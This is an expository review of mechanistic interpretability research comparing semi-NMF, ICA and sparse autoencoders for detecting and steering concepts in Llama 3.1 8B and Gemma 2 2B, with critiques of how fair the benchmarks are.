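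Components without a match are harder to interpret. ICA may have found something that the SAE missed, but the SAE could also represent the same thing with several features, or omit it because it barely affects the reconstruction. Whitening gives low-variance directions the same weight as others in ICA, so many unmatched components might have little importance to the model. Ablating them and measuring the change in next-token loss would help determine how much they matter.

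The comparison also helps check labels. The SAE feature nearest to the "conditional repetition" component had a public label about numbers and symbols in mathematics or programming. Liu and Han found that it also responded to repeated, template-like text that was not code. Using both methods can therefore reveal examples that an analyst would miss with only one.

### Detecting concepts with semi-NMF

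Shafran and colleagues compared semi-NMF with two kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The first were public SAEs from Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, trained on the outputs of MLP layers. The second were small SAEs that the team trained on the MLP activations of the same 200 sentences, with 100 features to match semi-NMF's 100 components.

The detection score described earlier compares sentences about a component's label with neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity between the component and any token's activation. They averaged these values over each group of sentences and calculated

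$$S = \log \frac{\bar a_{\text{concept}}}{\bar a_{\text{neutral}}}.$$

Averages of 0.3 and 0.1 give a score of about 1.1. Semi-NMF generally matched or outperformed the public SAEs, and it outperformed the small SAEs.

The logarithm makes the score higher for components that are almost unrelated to neutral text. Averages of 0.5 and 0.3 give a score of about 0.5, while averages of 0.3 and 0.1 give about 1.1, although both pairs differ by 0.2. Semi-NMF components also lie in the space of a Llama MLP layer's 14,336 neurons, while public SAE features lie in the space of its 4,096-dimensional output, and typical background similarities may differ between these spaces. Cosine similarity also ignores the thresholds in an SAE's encoder, which are meant to keep a feature at zero on unrelated text. I would therefore not read much into a small difference between these scores.

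### Steering with semi-NMF

In the more demanding steering test, Shafran and colleagues gave the model the prompt "I think that" and added a component while it wrote a continuation. To compare components fairly, they adjusted the strength until the model's output probabilities had shifted by a fixed amount, measured by KL divergence. They tried seven amounts, added the component with a positive and a negative sign, and sampled eight continuations each time, which gave $7 \times 2 \times 8 = 112$ continuations per component.

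GPT-4o-mini rated every continuation from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the labelled concept, and from 0 to 2 for fluency. The main score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings,

$$\frac{2cf}{c+f},$$

which is low if either is low. A continuation with a concept rating of 2 and a fluency rating of 0.2 scores only 0.36. For each component, the researchers kept the best result among the 14 combinations of strength and sign.

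People also rated 50 of the examples as a check on the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the judge's. This is strong agreement, although with 50 examples the true value could plausibly be anywhere from the high 0.60s to the high 0.80s. The check shows that the judge ranks continuations much as people do, but the judge could still favour continuations from some methods over others.

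The baselines included difference-in-means, a supervised method. For each concept, the researchers generated 72 sentences that expressed it and 72 neutral ones, averaged the token activations of each set and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction can also include any other difference between the two sets. If the sentences about dogs are more cheerful than the neutral ones, the direction for dogs will contain some cheerfulness.

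Semi-NMF scored higher than both kinds of SAE at every layer tested, and it often equalled or beat difference-in-means. Its own average scores in Llama were:

| Layer | 0 | 8 | 16 | 23 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering score (0 to 2) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

These scores are low in absolute terms. Even at layer 23, a typical component steers the text weakly or makes it less fluent. Early layers have relatively high concept ratings but low overall scores, because a change there passes through the rest of the network and tends to degrade the text.

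### Is the comparison with SAEs fair?

Shafran and colleagues tuned the small SAEs extensively. They trained 252 of them, with two designs, three learning rates and three levels of sparsity at each of 14 layers, and chose among 2,520 saved versions. But the SAEs had too little data, since the 200 sentences contain roughly a millionth of the tokens that a Gemma Scope SAE receives. Shafran and colleagues report that weak penalties left the features too dense, while strong ones left many features permanently inactive. The result is useful to someone who has only a few hundred sentences and needs to choose a method, but it doesn't show how the methods would compare given enough text to train an SAE properly.

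The comparison with public SAEs has the opposite problem. The SAEs had far more data, but the test suited semi-NMF. Shafran and colleagues drew 100 SAE features at random from each layer's dictionary, which covers all kinds of text, whereas the semi-NMF components came from sentences written to express 20 concepts that already had clear labels. A random SAE feature might represent a fragment of a web address or a rare surname, which is harder to express than a labelled concept in a fluent continuation of "I think that".

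The labels also differ, since the detection test used existing Neuronpedia descriptions for the public SAEs and new ones for the semi-NMF components. If an old description is wrong, the feature gets a low score even when it responds consistently to something else. A fairer test would take the SAE features that are most active on the same 200 sentences and label them with the same prompt.

Difference-in-means is a better comparison because Shafran and colleagues built one set of directions for the concepts that semi-NMF had found. Both methods then had to steer towards the same concepts, so easier concepts alone can't explain semi-NMF's good results against it. I think this is the paper's best evidence that semi-NMF components are useful for steering.

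Shafran and colleagues left out ICA and PCA because earlier work had found them weaker than SAEs in tests of causal effects. One of the two studies they cite for ICA is the 2023 comparison, whose ICA fit now looks questionable. Liu and Han's later results make ICA an obvious baseline for any new version of the experiment.

### Testing both factorisations on the same activations

Liu and Han did not test semi-NMF either. The two main studies of language models also used different parts of the network, different amounts of text and different tests, so their results can't be combined into a ranking. The closest to a direct comparison is the collage experiment in *Archetypal SAE*, where semi-NMF, ICA and a TopK SAE detected objects about equally well, but it used an image model and so provides little evidence about text.

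In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe semi-NMF as competitive with SAEs in small-scale evaluations, but say that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited. This claim is more modest than the one in the original semi-NMF paper, although Or Shafran and Mor Geva worked on both. The survey's authors leave open whether ICA is mainly a simple baseline or a method with much more potential. The favourable results for each method come from the researchers who proposed or improved it, so independent replications would be especially valuable.

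Shafran has since worked on a method that scales further. *From Directions to Regions* describes 12 mixtures of factor analysers, each trained on 100 million activations from Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 2B, with up to 32,000 regions. In most settings, steering with the centre of a region worked better than steering with an SAE feature, and the scores were typically about twice as high. The interventions are different, however. Steering with an SAE feature normally adds a direction to the activation $x$, while steering with a region moves the activation towards the region's centre $\mu$:

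$$x \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\mu.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this replaces the activation completely. Part of the improvement may therefore come from how the researchers intervened. They could test this by moving activations towards the average activation on the examples that activate an SAE feature most strongly.

*MAxBench* (September 2026) is a benchmark that offers a better way to compare dictionaries of different kinds. It starts from a concept with labelled examples and picks the best match in each dictionary. For a mixture of 9,000 regions, it chooses the region whose average probability rises most on examples of the concept compared with other text. For an SAE, it finds the features that best predict the concept. This tests every method on the same concepts, without relying on labels written by a language model.

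The same procedure would work for semi-NMF and ICA, but the two methods suit different sites. Semi-NMF with sparse components is designed for MLP neurons, but Llama's MLP layers are so wide that, even with a million tokens, ICA could gain about 200 in excess kurtosis by pointing a component at a single token. The analyst would have to collect far more tokens or reduce the dimensions first. The residual stream is smaller and suits ICA better, but the analyst would have to drop semi-NMF's sparsity rule there. Running both methods at both sites would show how much of any difference comes from the method and how much from the site.
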